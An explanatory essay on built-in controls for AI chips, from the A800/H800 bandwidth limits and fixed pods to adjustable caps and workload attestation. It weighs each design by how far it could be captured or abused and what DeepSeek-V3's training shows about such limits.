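# Single-purpose controls on AI chips compared with general remote control

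## What a control built into an AI chip is, and how it could be misused

A control built into an AI chip is a circuit, or a piece of locked software, that limits what the chip's owner can do with it or reports on what the owner has done. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) calls these controls "hardware-enabled mechanisms". It says they attract interest partly because, without export controls, keeping AI out of hostile hands could require a surveillance regime that damages both the economy and democratic values. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, extend the term to network cards and switches, and point out that some controls might need only a software update to existing hardware.

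The proposals differ widely in how much power they create. A narrow mechanism can only enforce, or report compliance with, one rule fixed in advance, such as a limit on the speed of the links between chips. General remote control lets an authority restrict chips at its discretion after they are sold. For example, it could let one company use its chips this week and stop another. Many designs fall between the two. Any of them could be captured, meaning that someone could use the control for purposes other than those that justified building it.

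### Why regulators look at chips and the links between them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers use many. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example. Engineers divide the training data among groups of chips. Each group works out how the weights should change, and the groups then exchange and average their results before the next step. Engineers also divide the model itself among the chips in each group, so those chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

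A simplified calculation shows why the links (the interconnect) matter. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of changes at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes. Moving it takes two seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, but more than three minutes at one gigabyte a second. Over 100,000 exchanges, the slower link adds about seven and a half months, during which expensive chips sit mostly idle. Real systems spread the traffic over many links and compute while they send, but they still face this basic constraint, so a limit on links could slow large training runs while barely affecting small jobs. The constraint may be loosening. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the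 frontier.

Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Few companies can make the advanced ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, and that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Those four and Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A government that can bind these few firms can put a control into nearly every new AI chip. A brief from the United Nations (2025) lists changes to chip designs, along with control over the movement of chips, as a promising way to verify what AI developers do.

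Such a rule would affect very few chips overall, since O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. But the rule would affect many users beyond the best-known laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had under 4 million H100-equivalents (computing power counted in H100s) at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Five cloud companies held 71% of the total, as Epoch AI calculates, and a captured control could also hurt their customers, including many businesses and researchers who will never train a frontier model.

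The concentration may not last. Chinese-made AI chips passed half of China's market in 2026, although Nvidia still leads in frontier training there (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A control that Washington requires of Nvidia would not affect Huawei's chips. Lithography machines, which print chips, remain a bottleneck for China. It produces about five a year, compared with 130 for the Dutch firm ASML, and its prototype of the most advanced type has yet to make a chip (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Ansari thinks the window for hardware controls is closing, and cites an estimate that the more ambitious ones need 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

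### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

Most of the proposed controls depend on public-key signatures. One party generates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). It can use the private key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

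Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's parts, such as its clock, memory and links. Signed firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, so a device that holds the matching public key can reject a forged or altered version.

Secure boot applies that check every time the device powers on. A small program that nobody can alter verifies the firmware's signature before anything else runs, and if the check fails, the device does not start.

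The chain of checks has to begin with something that no earlier step has checked. This starting point, called the root of trust, is the set of keys and circuits that all the other security features depend on. In the H100, it consists of keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip during manufacture.

A chip can also hold its own private key and use it to sign statements about its identity, software or work, which is called attestation. Cloud companies already use these features to assure customers that nobody is reading their data. Ansari warns that the features were never meant to keep out an owner with physical access to the chip, and an owner who wants to escape a control has that access.

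How hard a rule is to change depends on whether it is built into the chip's circuitry or written in its firmware. No key can lift a speed limit built into the circuitry, but whoever holds the signing key can change one written in firmware. Secure boot stops the owner from deleting the limit, but it also loads any new version the key holder signs. The owner can decline an update, unless the chip stops working without it. So a manufacturer of chips with updatable firmware already has some remote power over them, even if no government has asked for it.

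### Who could capture a control

The authority that runs the control is the most obvious party to misuse it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists surveillance of legitimate research, suppression of commercial competitors and politically motivated denial of computing as possible abuses. The authority could commit all of these by using its ordinary powers for a different reason, without breaking into anything.

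A later government may inherit the control from a well-meaning one. Policy on AI can change within the life of a chip, which O'Gara and colleagues take to be around three years. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report large training runs, and in January 2025 a new administration revoked it. That reversal loosened the rules, but a successor that wanted to tighten them would have the same control available.

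Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to want these controls. O'Gara and colleagues count it as a benefit that chip companies could enforce their terms of service. For example, some Nvidia customers have violated those terms by wiring together cheaper gaming chips for AI training, and a control could keep each product to its intended market. Customers may see this differently, because a regulator who required such a control for public safety would also give the company a tool for setting prices.

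An intruder needs to steal keys, and the potential damage depends on which ones. A thief with one chip's private key can forge that chip's reports, while a thief with the key an authority uses to sign permissions or firmware could command every chip that accepts that signature. O'Gara and colleagues note that holding such power would make a monitoring agency a target, even if the agency itself behaved perfectly. Ansari makes a similar distinction for physical attacks: opening and editing chips one at a time is implausible on a large scale even for a state, whereas a backdoor inserted at the design stage or the factory spreads through a whole production run.

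A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones with a built-in way for government agencies to listen once they had established their authority to do so. Critics raised privacy objections and pointed to technical weaknesses that could leak messages to others. The chip never came into wide use.

O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how much a captured chip control would add to what governments can do already, since authoritarian states have facial recognition and internet censorship. That seems a fair reply to worries about surveillance, but a much weaker one to worries about cutting off access to computing, because few governments today can switch off computers inside another country. Ansari draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent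 of its member states and cannot shut one down remotely.

### Four categories of guarantee

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful classification of these powers. It proposes a device called a flexHEG, in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors what goes in and out. The same hardware could provide four quite different kinds of guarantee, depending on how its makers configure it.

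Verification lets an owner prove a claim about its chips to an outsider. For example, each chip in a cluster could record how many operations it contributed to a model. The chips could then add up these counts and sign a single statement that the total stayed below a threshold, without revealing anything else. They would not block any computation. Petrie and colleagues argue that such a system gives states no new coercive power, though they accept that a government could compel owners to make the disclosures.

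Rules go further, because the chip itself prevents violations. It might halt any training run that exceeds a set amount of computing. A ruleset normally applies to all chips alike, so whoever writes it cannot easily target one company. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules has great power over how people use the devices, and that exercising this power takes very few resources.

With a binding commitment, the owner chooses a rule and locks a chip into it for a fixed period. The owner cannot remove the lock early and can prove to others that it is on. Two rival laboratories, or two states, could bind themselves in exchange for the same promise from the other. This requires no outside rule-maker, although a government might pressure an owner to volunteer.

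Discretionary enforcement makes some or all uses of a chip depend on an authority's approval. The main example is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. The argument for it is that a chip cannot detect a user's intent. If someone uses AI to search a computer system for weaknesses, the computation looks the same whether they plan to repair them or exploit them. An authority may know from an audit or from intelligence who the user is and what they intend, and it can act on that knowledge against one owner, which a rule applied to every chip cannot do. Anyone who seized control of the system would want the same freedom to act on outside knowledge.

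These categories show that "narrow" can describe at least three separate things: the act a control can perform, the targets it can reach, and the power to change its rule later. A control is often narrow in one sense but not in another. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on the number of chips that may connect to each other. The act is narrow, but a regulator could raise or lower the cap for each owner. An updatable ruleset for all chips cannot single out a victim, but its effects are potentially very wide. Some designs that seem to treat all chips alike can still be used against particular ones. Petrie and colleagues class location restrictions as discretionary, even where every chip has to pass the same test, because whoever runs the reference servers that confirm a chip's position could refuse to answer a chip that identifies itself.

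### Five questions for comparing designs

Three questions follow directly from those dimensions, and two more cover failure and surveillance.

1. *What can the mechanism do?* It may send a report, slow one function or stop the chip altogether, and this sets the upper limit on the damage a captor can cause.
2. *Can it single out one chip or owner?* If it can't, a captor who wants to hurt a rival must also hurt its own firms and allies that use the same chips.
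3. *Who can change its rule after sale?* The answer may be nobody, one holder of a signing key, or several approvers who must all sign.
4. *What happens if the controller falls silent or turns hostile?* A factory-set limit carries on as before. An off-switch is another matter. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner can block any "stop" message, since the owner controls what reaches the chip, so a reliable off-switch has to take the form of a permission that runs out. A controller that goes bankrupt or loses its keys then stops the chips just as surely as one that means to.
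5. *What information does it send back?* A mechanism that blocks nothing can still reveal where an owner's chips are or what they are working on.

There is no accepted way to measure the risk of capture. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, but the scale concerns whether engineers can build them. For remote disablement, Ansari also considers politics, rating it as needing research technically and as speculative politically because of worries about sovereignty. The political rating reflects whether states would accept the control and doesn't estimate how often someone would abuse it. A comparison therefore has to rest on what each design makes possible and on the record of deployed devices. That record is thin. Even the Clipper chip, the best-known precedent, is better evidence of public resistance than of abuse, because so few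 people ever used it.

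## The A800 and H800: a bandwidth limit set at the factory

From late 2022 to late 2023, Nvidia sold two AI chips in China, the A800 and the H800, with slower links to other chips than the versions it sold elsewhere. Nvidia slowed the links because US export rules would otherwise have required a licence, which officials would usually have refused. No law ordered the company to build a control into the chips.

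### Two thresholds, and a chip that met only one

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the rule in October 2022 to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory.

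The tests were probably paired because large training runs depend on fast links as well as fast chips. Both thresholds were very close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, only 4% over the threshold. Its NVLink connections, Nvidia's own fast links between chips, carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

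A chip that fell below either threshold was exempt from the licence requirement, and Nvidia chose to lower the link bandwidth. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported, about a month after the rule came out, that Chinese server makers were offering the A800. A distributor's specifications listed its link bandwidth as 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia told Lee that production had begun in the third quarter, so the redesign was ready within weeks of the rule, if not before it. Nvidia had reason to hurry because it expected the restrictions to affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter.

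Nvidia then did the same with the H100. In the version for large servers, known as SXM, Nvidia says the H100's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second. The H800's carries 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek about their hardware.

| Chip | NVLink speed, both directions together | Who gives the figure |
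|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | Nvidia |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | A Chinese distributor, reported by Lee |
| H100 (SXM) | 900 GB/s | Nvidia |
| H800 (SXM) | 400 GB/s | Zhao and colleagues |

The server maker Lenovo sold the H800 in China, Hong Kong and Macau, where it did not offer the H100. Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, lists only two differences between the chips: NVLink speed and performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. The H800 therefore kept the H100's speed at the calculations used in AI training. The rule's formula gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the A100's. The rule set no limit on the processing power of chips with slow links, so a Chinese company could legally buy a chip with far more computing power than the A100, which the rule had just cut off.

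### No key and no switch

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed, so a chip that could regain 600 gigabytes a second through new firmware would have needed a licence from the start. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". If so, the limit was close to the narrowest control a chip could carry. Nobody could change it after the sale or use it to control anything else, it had no key that could be stolen, and it sent no information back to anyone.

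The H800 shares the H100's design, so Nvidia presumably kept the control over the chip that comes with signing its firmware. The bandwidth limit did not add to that control.

The bureau exercised all its discretion before the sale, when it chose the thresholds. It set them in a published rule that applied the same test to every Chinese buyer of a given chip. The bureau could still single out buyers, and it did so in the same rule, which tightened restrictions on 28 named organisations in China.

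Officials can also misuse the power to choose a threshold, and in this case they used it with limited outside scrutiny. The bureau consulted its technical advisory committees but put the rule into force before taking public comments. Some commenters objected, and the bureau replied that national security had required speed. Companies could still read the thresholds and dispute them in public. A chip's owner has no such opportunity when the manufacturer or a government disables the chip with a secret command.

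### What DeepSeek did with slower links

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of what a developer could do under the limit. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days for the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. That widely quoted figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading American models of the time.

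Zhao and colleagues describe designing the model and its training around the hardware. During training, they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations inside each layer across several chips, because the slower NVLink made it inefficient.

V3 is also a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token, which saves a great deal of computing. But the experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens have to travel between machines. DeepSeek found that this traffic would take about as long as the computation.

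The engineers reduced the delay in several ways. They sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one, which halved the data on the outward trip. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server and then moves between the chips inside that server over NVLink, so the network carries at most four copies instead of as many as eight. A scheduling method called DualPipe hid most of the remaining delay by letting chips compute on one batch of data while another was in transit. Communication still used some computing power, taking up as many as 20 of the processor blocks on each chip during training.

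Much of this work would have been worth doing without an export rule, because the slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster ran between servers, where the H800's limit did not apply. Those links carried 50 gigabytes a second per chip in each direction. Inside a server, the H800's NVLink carried 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, four times as fast, while an H100's would have been nine times as fast. DeepSeek also gave each server eight network cards to compensate for the slower NVLink, and the limit on the chip did not prevent this.

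DeepSeek reported no comparison run on H100s, so its results don't show how much time or money the limit added to training. Its skilled team still trained a leading model under the limit. A much lower link speed might have made a greater difference. Later proposals apply this idea by allowing fast links only within small pods of chips, although training methods that need little communication would weaken any such limit.

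Tighter limits would also affect people who only want to run a finished model. Zhao and colleagues calculated the fastest speed at which V3 could answer a user if each chip held one expert and processed 32 tokens at a time:

- In each layer, a token consists of about 7,000 numbers and travels to nine experts. It goes out at one byte per number and returns at two.
- For 32 tokens, that makes about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes a second.
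- With two batches taking turns and 61 layers to pass through, each new token takes at least 14.76 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second.

The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, the speed of a later Nvidia system that links 72 chips. These figures are theoretical maximums, and they concern links that the 2022 rule did not restrict. But they suggest that a limit strict enough to hinder large training runs could also slow down a company that only serves a large model to its customers.

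### Why the 2023 rule dropped the link test

Fortune (2023) reported that by October 2023 the Biden administration wanted to stop Nvidia's sales of modified chips to China. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 more than a year later, so the model did not cause this change in policy. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". When it announced the new rule, the Bureau said it had removed interconnect bandwidth as a parameter on the basis of public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security.

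The bureau wrote in reply to a commenter that it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter. This contradicts the new thresholds, which limit processing and performance density but not links.

Under the new rule, a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest controls. An A800 with the A100's processing power scores 4,992, so its slower links no longer kept it outside those controls, and DIGITIMES named it among the affected products. A data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 also fell under the strictest controls if its performance density, meaning its score per square millimetre of chip, reached 5.92. The bureau added this second test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. Less dense chips with middling scores went into a lower tier, and exporters could sell these chips to China if they first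 notified the bureau and it did not object.

Link speed remained part of US policy for a little longer. As Ansari notes, the executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. These thresholds determined which clusters had to be reported to the government and did not restrict anyone's chips.

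### The chips already in China

The new export rule took effect on November 17, 2023, but it did nothing to the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies already owned. DeepSeek was running V3 for its users on H800s at the end of 2024, and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues still described the H800 as their hardware. By then US officials considered such chips too capable to sell to China, but they could not use the bandwidth limit to slow the existing ones further.

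Because the limit was set at the factory, no one could tighten it on chips already sold when it proved weak, but no one could turn it against a particular owner either. If a Chinese hospital had bought H800s to analyse medical scans, neither a later US government, an intruder at Nvidia nor a commercial rival could have used the limit to punish it.

The date of a rule also matters more when the limit is set at the factory, because every chip sold before a correction keeps the old limit for its working life. The bureau told one commenter that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. A regulator that cannot correct mistakes on chips already sold has a reason to set strict thresholds at first and give little warning, and both choices hurt buyers who have done nothing wrong.

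The government could still limit future sales by lowering a threshold, refusing a licence or restricting a named company. This power may have constrained DeepSeek more than the slow links did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held them to just over two thousand. They do not say which constraints they mean. The 2023 rule had cut off sales of H800s, and the 2022 rule already restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers.

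The sales controls also had gaps. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Selling a slower version in one market achieves little if buyers can get the full-speed version elsewhere. Ansari points out that the export controls included no way to check who used a chip after its sale.

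## Fixed pods and adjustable caps on links between chips

The A800 and H800 had slower direct links to every neighboring chip. A stricter limit keeps links fast inside a small group of chips, called a pod, and makes the connection out of the pod very slow. Owners could still run finished models and train modest ones, because that work fits inside a pod, but they would struggle to combine many pods into one large training run.

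### A limit around the pod

The Bureau of Industry and Security raised this idea in October 2023, in the same rule that dropped its test of each chip's link speed. It asked the public to propose products that it could exempt from the new export controls because buyers could not easily use them to train the largest models. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their ordinary processors and network cards, that could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the set. The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and asked what they would cost, how long they would take to reach the market and whether anyone would buy them.

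One gigabyte a second is a severe limit for a whole pod. In the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, the network links of any 256 chips had a combined speed of 12,800 gigabytes a second in each direction.

In a 2024 report for the US research organisation RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues called such a pod a "fixed set". Kulp also co-wrote the O'Gara paper, which describes how a fixed set would work. The manufacturer authorises each chip at assembly to make fast connections only with the other chips in its pod. The chips then test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any. In the bureau's version, each device also signs a message to the others with a private key held in tamper-proof circuitry, so that the chips can recognise one another.

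Nobody has to approve anything after the sale, so a regulator that turned hostile could not use the limit to slow down a particular hospital or newspaper. It could only change the terms for pods not yet sold. But a pod is more complicated than an A800, with keys and the ability to disable itself, and a fault in the self-test could shut down an honest owner's chips. If the list of permitted partners is stored in firmware, whoever signs the firmware can rewrite the list. To make the pod as fixed as the A800's limit was said to be, the manufacturer would have to fuse the list permanently into the chips.

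A pod limit slows large training runs but does not prevent them. A single pod of 256 H800s, working as efficiently as DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048, would need about 454 days to train DeepSeek-V3 instead of 57. That delay would put a developer well behind its rivals, but a pod of 256 chips four times as fast would finish in under four months. A limit on the number of chips therefore weakens with each new generation unless regulators keep reducing the maximum pod size.

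### How much a slow link delays training

A developer with several pods would normally train a full copy of the model in each one. After every step, the developer would average the pods' gradients, which are the numbers used to adjust each weight.

For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of gradients is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each pod has to send its own set and receive the average back, which moves about 280 gigabytes and takes 280 seconds over a link of 1 gigabyte a second. If the pods exchange after every 10-second step, they compute for 10 seconds out of every 290, and training takes 29 times as long as it would with instant links.

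The exchange takes just as long if it happens less often, but the pods get more work done in between:

| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Exchange time | Effect on total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 280 s | 29 times as long |
| 10 | 100 s | 280 s | 3.8 times as long |
| 100 | 1,000 s | 280 s | 28% longer |
| 500 | 5,000 s | 280 s | 5.6% longer |

This calculation assumes that the chips sit idle during each exchange and that nobody compresses the gradients, which exaggerates the delay. It also assumes that the link always runs at full speed and that the model learns just as well when the pods exchange less often, which may understate the delay.

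The bureau's example would have allowed a fast link in one direction if the other was slow. In that case an exchange would take about 140 seconds, and training with an exchange at every step would take 15 times as long. Exchanges also take longer for larger models. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would need about 45 minutes per exchange, which would add 54% to the training time even with 500 ten-second steps between exchanges.

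### Training methods that need less communication

Researchers have been working on this kind of infrequent exchange, mostly so that developers can train one model in several places at once. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then average their changes. Scher and Thiergart (2024) collected the early results in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. With 500 steps between exchanges, a model with 150 million weights performed about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. In a later test, a model with 1.1 billion weights performed slightly worse with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse again with 500. Another team made a similar method work at 7 billion weights, but apparently did not adjust its comparison for the computing used.

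Compression can also reduce communication. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the results, although its developers tested it on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that the two reductions together could cut communication by a factor of 10,000.

More recent results are similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 result in which Google DeepMind cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with comparable model performance. Ansari reports training runs across continents that reached 10 billion weights. That is 67 times the size of the smallest DiLoCo model above, but DeepSeek-V3 is 67 times larger again. These results therefore do not show how well the methods work on the largest models, which a pod limit is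 meant to prevent.

If a hundredfold saving did carry over to large models, the 1-gigabyte limit would lose most of its effect. In the 70-billion-weight example, each exchange would take 2.8 seconds, and training with an exchange at every step would take 28% longer instead of 29 times as long. A well-funded developer would probably accept that delay. Al Ramiah and colleagues have reason to want the limit to work, since they propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, but they conclude that fixed pods are worth pursuing only alongside controls that track or cap total computing. They also worry that a developer could divide a forbidden run into smaller jobs that each obey the limit.

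O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralised training to weaken limits on clusters more than it weakens operating licences or location checks. This is a problem for anyone who prefers narrow mechanisms, because it gives regulators a reason to move towards controls that are easier to abuse.

### How tight a fixed limit could be

One response is to make the limit far stricter. Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this is possible because running a text model takes very little bandwidth. A token fits into about two bytes, whereas a set of gradients is as large as the model itself.

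They work through the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, and a pod of 128 H100s:

- Ordinary training took 6.2 seconds per step and would need about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
- Reading users' text at full speed would need about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
- Training with their assumed 10,000-fold saving would need about 13 megabytes a second.

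They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second in each direction, which leaves enough room for text but would slow even the more efficient training about a hundredfold. They also consider a developer that splits one enormous model across 128 pods, with some of its layers in each. Even with a hundredfold gain from compression and similar savings, that developer would train about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta did.

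The limit would slow training less for smaller models. Under the same assumptions, the 70-billion-weight model would need only 1.4 megabytes a second, so its training would take about eleven times as long. Scher and Thiergart offer their figure only as an illustration, noting that it doesn't account for future training methods and that little public data exists on how much text large pods can process.

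A limit this strict would also interfere with ordinary use. Loading Llama onto a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment that allows an occasional fast transfer, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that produce images or video might need an exemption. Scher and Thiergart also expect the right limit to change as training methods do. For example, developers may come to use most of their computing power for generating training data with models, which needs no more bandwidth than serving customers does.

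Somebody has to decide on each of these adjustments after the sale. But at 1 gigabyte a second, Llama would load in about 14 minutes, and nobody would have to open a faster link. A loose limit can therefore stay fixed for the life of the pod, without the exceptions that someone would have to manage under a tight one.

That person does not need remote control. Scher and Thiergart propose putting the limit in network equipment and having inspectors and security cameras check it. An inspector who sees the owner's staff plug in a faster cable can report a violation but cannot slow the pod from another country. But if the equipment requires a signed permission to open the fast link, whoever signs can withhold it from a single owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that regulators could introduce slow cables and separated pods fairly quickly, since neither needs new chips, but both depend on continued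 oversight of the building. Limits inside the chips would probably take years to develop but would be more robust.

### From a fixed pod to an adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap as an alternative to the fixed pod. It lets any authorised chips connect to one another, up to a maximum number that a regulator can change later.

| Stage | Fixed pod | Adjustable cap |
|---|---|---|
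| Assembly | The manufacturer decides which chips may connect | The manufacturer gives each chip a cryptographic identity |
| Two chips connect | Each confirms that the other belongs to its pod | Each confirms the other's identity and applies the cap |
| Normal use | Membership stays the same | Chips periodically check the current cap |
| The regulator changes its policy | Only pods not yet sold are different | Chips already in use may connect to more or fewer others |

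Fixed pods and adjustable caps need much of the same hardware, including chips that can identify one another and detect tampering. The manufacturer sets a fixed pod's limit at the factory, but chips with an adjustable cap also accept new limits from outside, so someone can change the cap on any day.

An adjustable cap has the advantage that a regulator can change it after the chips are sold. The US government could not tighten the limit on H800s that Nvidia had already sold in China, but it could have lowered an adjustable cap. A regulator could also raise the cap for a developer that had passed a safety audit, or lower everyone's cap as chips and training methods improved.

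The regulator could also set a different cap for each owner, according to what that owner is authorised to do, and an official could use this feature to hurt one company. When the cap falls, the chips automatically limit or shut down their communication. If an official lowered the cap to eight for a developer training a model on 10,000 chips, the training run would stop while the developer's competitors carried on. A cap of one would also prevent the developer from running any model too large for a single chip, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta ran on 16 chips in its published tests. The cap wouldn't affect someone using a single chip, but it comes close to an off-switch for a large AI company unless the circuitry guarantees a minimum cluster size, as some later designs do.

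Caps for individual owners would also require the regulator to know who owns each chip and to update its records after every resale. A fixed pod requires no such records, because its limit is the same for every owner.

A regulator could instead be required to apply the same cap to all chips. Anyone who captured this control to cripple one company would then have to restrict everyone else too. This protects small users well, but it does less for the largest developers, because a cap of 50,000 chips would affect only the handful of companies with bigger clusters.

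Lowering a cap is harder than raising one, because an owner can block the message, just as it can block a command to stop. A reduction is reliable only if the old cap expires and the chip falls back to a lower one until it receives a new signature. The cap then works much like an operating licence, and large clusters would shrink if the regulator lost its keys or closed down.

Designers could avoid this with a cap that can only be raised. A captor could refuse increases, or demand favours in return for them, but could not take away connections an owner already had. However, the regulator could never lower a cap it had set too high, and anyone who stole the signing key could permanently remove the limit from every chip they could reach.

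Encryption is one way to enforce either design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send to other chips, so that only devices with the right keys could read it. Owners might welcome this because it would stop a thief from copying a model by tapping the cables. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, and its successors would probably need similar circuits for NVLink. The manufacturer could install the keys once in a fixed pod, but an adjustable cap would require someone to keep issuing keys as clusters changed, and whoever issued them could also withhold them.

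Neither design is easy to secure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices might be enough to pass results between pods that are supposed to be separate. They also leave open whether regulators could adjust caps remotely without creating weaknesses that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit. A fixed pod that accepts no messages has no channel for remote adjustments that attackers could target.

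### Replacing chips that fail

Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators regularly replace parts. O'Gara and colleagues think this may be a particular problem for fixed pods, and they list secure replacement as an open question. A chip that fails in a sealed pod can't be replaced. If, for illustration, 5% of chips failed each year, a pod of 256 would have about 220 working chips after three years.

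Replacing a chip in a fixed pod requires the other chips to accept one that was not there at assembly. Someone has to authorise the replacement, most likely the manufacturer with a signed message, so the pod would still have a channel for changes. A thief with the signing key could add chips until the pod was large enough for a major training run. A government could order the manufacturer to refuse replacements to a company it disliked. That company would lose computing power only as fast as its chips wore out, which would give it time to go to court or find another supplier. It would not have that time if an official lowered an adjustable cap.

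Careful design could narrow the channel. The circuitry could fix the maximum number of chips in a pod, so that a valid signature could authorize only the replacement of one chip with another. Someone who stole the signing key could then not enlarge the pod, but the manufacturer could still refuse to authorize a repair. Spare chips would avoid the need for a signature. The manufacturer could build a pod with 270 chips and permanent circuitry that lets only 256 run at once, with a spare taking over whenever one failed. The buyer would pay for 14 chips that might never run, and once the spares were used up, each further failure would shrink the pod.

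## Workload attestation: chips that report but cannot block

With workload attestation, chips produce signed records of their work that outsiders can check. The owner can still run anything, whereas a limit on the links between chips makes some computations impractical for every owner. The records might show how many operations a training run used, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A regulator who dislikes what the records show has to respond through courts, sanctions or refused sales, because nothing in the chip can stop the work.

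### Proving that a chip is genuine

The attestation that cloud companies already use is simpler, and establishes only that a chip is genuine and runs approved software. On Nvidia's chips it works roughly like this:

1. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware ever has access to it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a real Nvidia chip.
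2. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the proof, sends a fresh random number. The chip's answer has to include it, so the owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The chip measures its own firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the underlying data.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its private key.
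5. The verifier checks the signature, checks that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values from Nvidia.

If everything matches, the customer's software sends the chip its secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. This check usually happens once, at startup, and doesn't show what the chip computes afterwards. To report on the work itself, the chip also needs a trusted meter whose readings it can sign. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting clock cycles, or some other sign of activity, inside a protected part of the chip.

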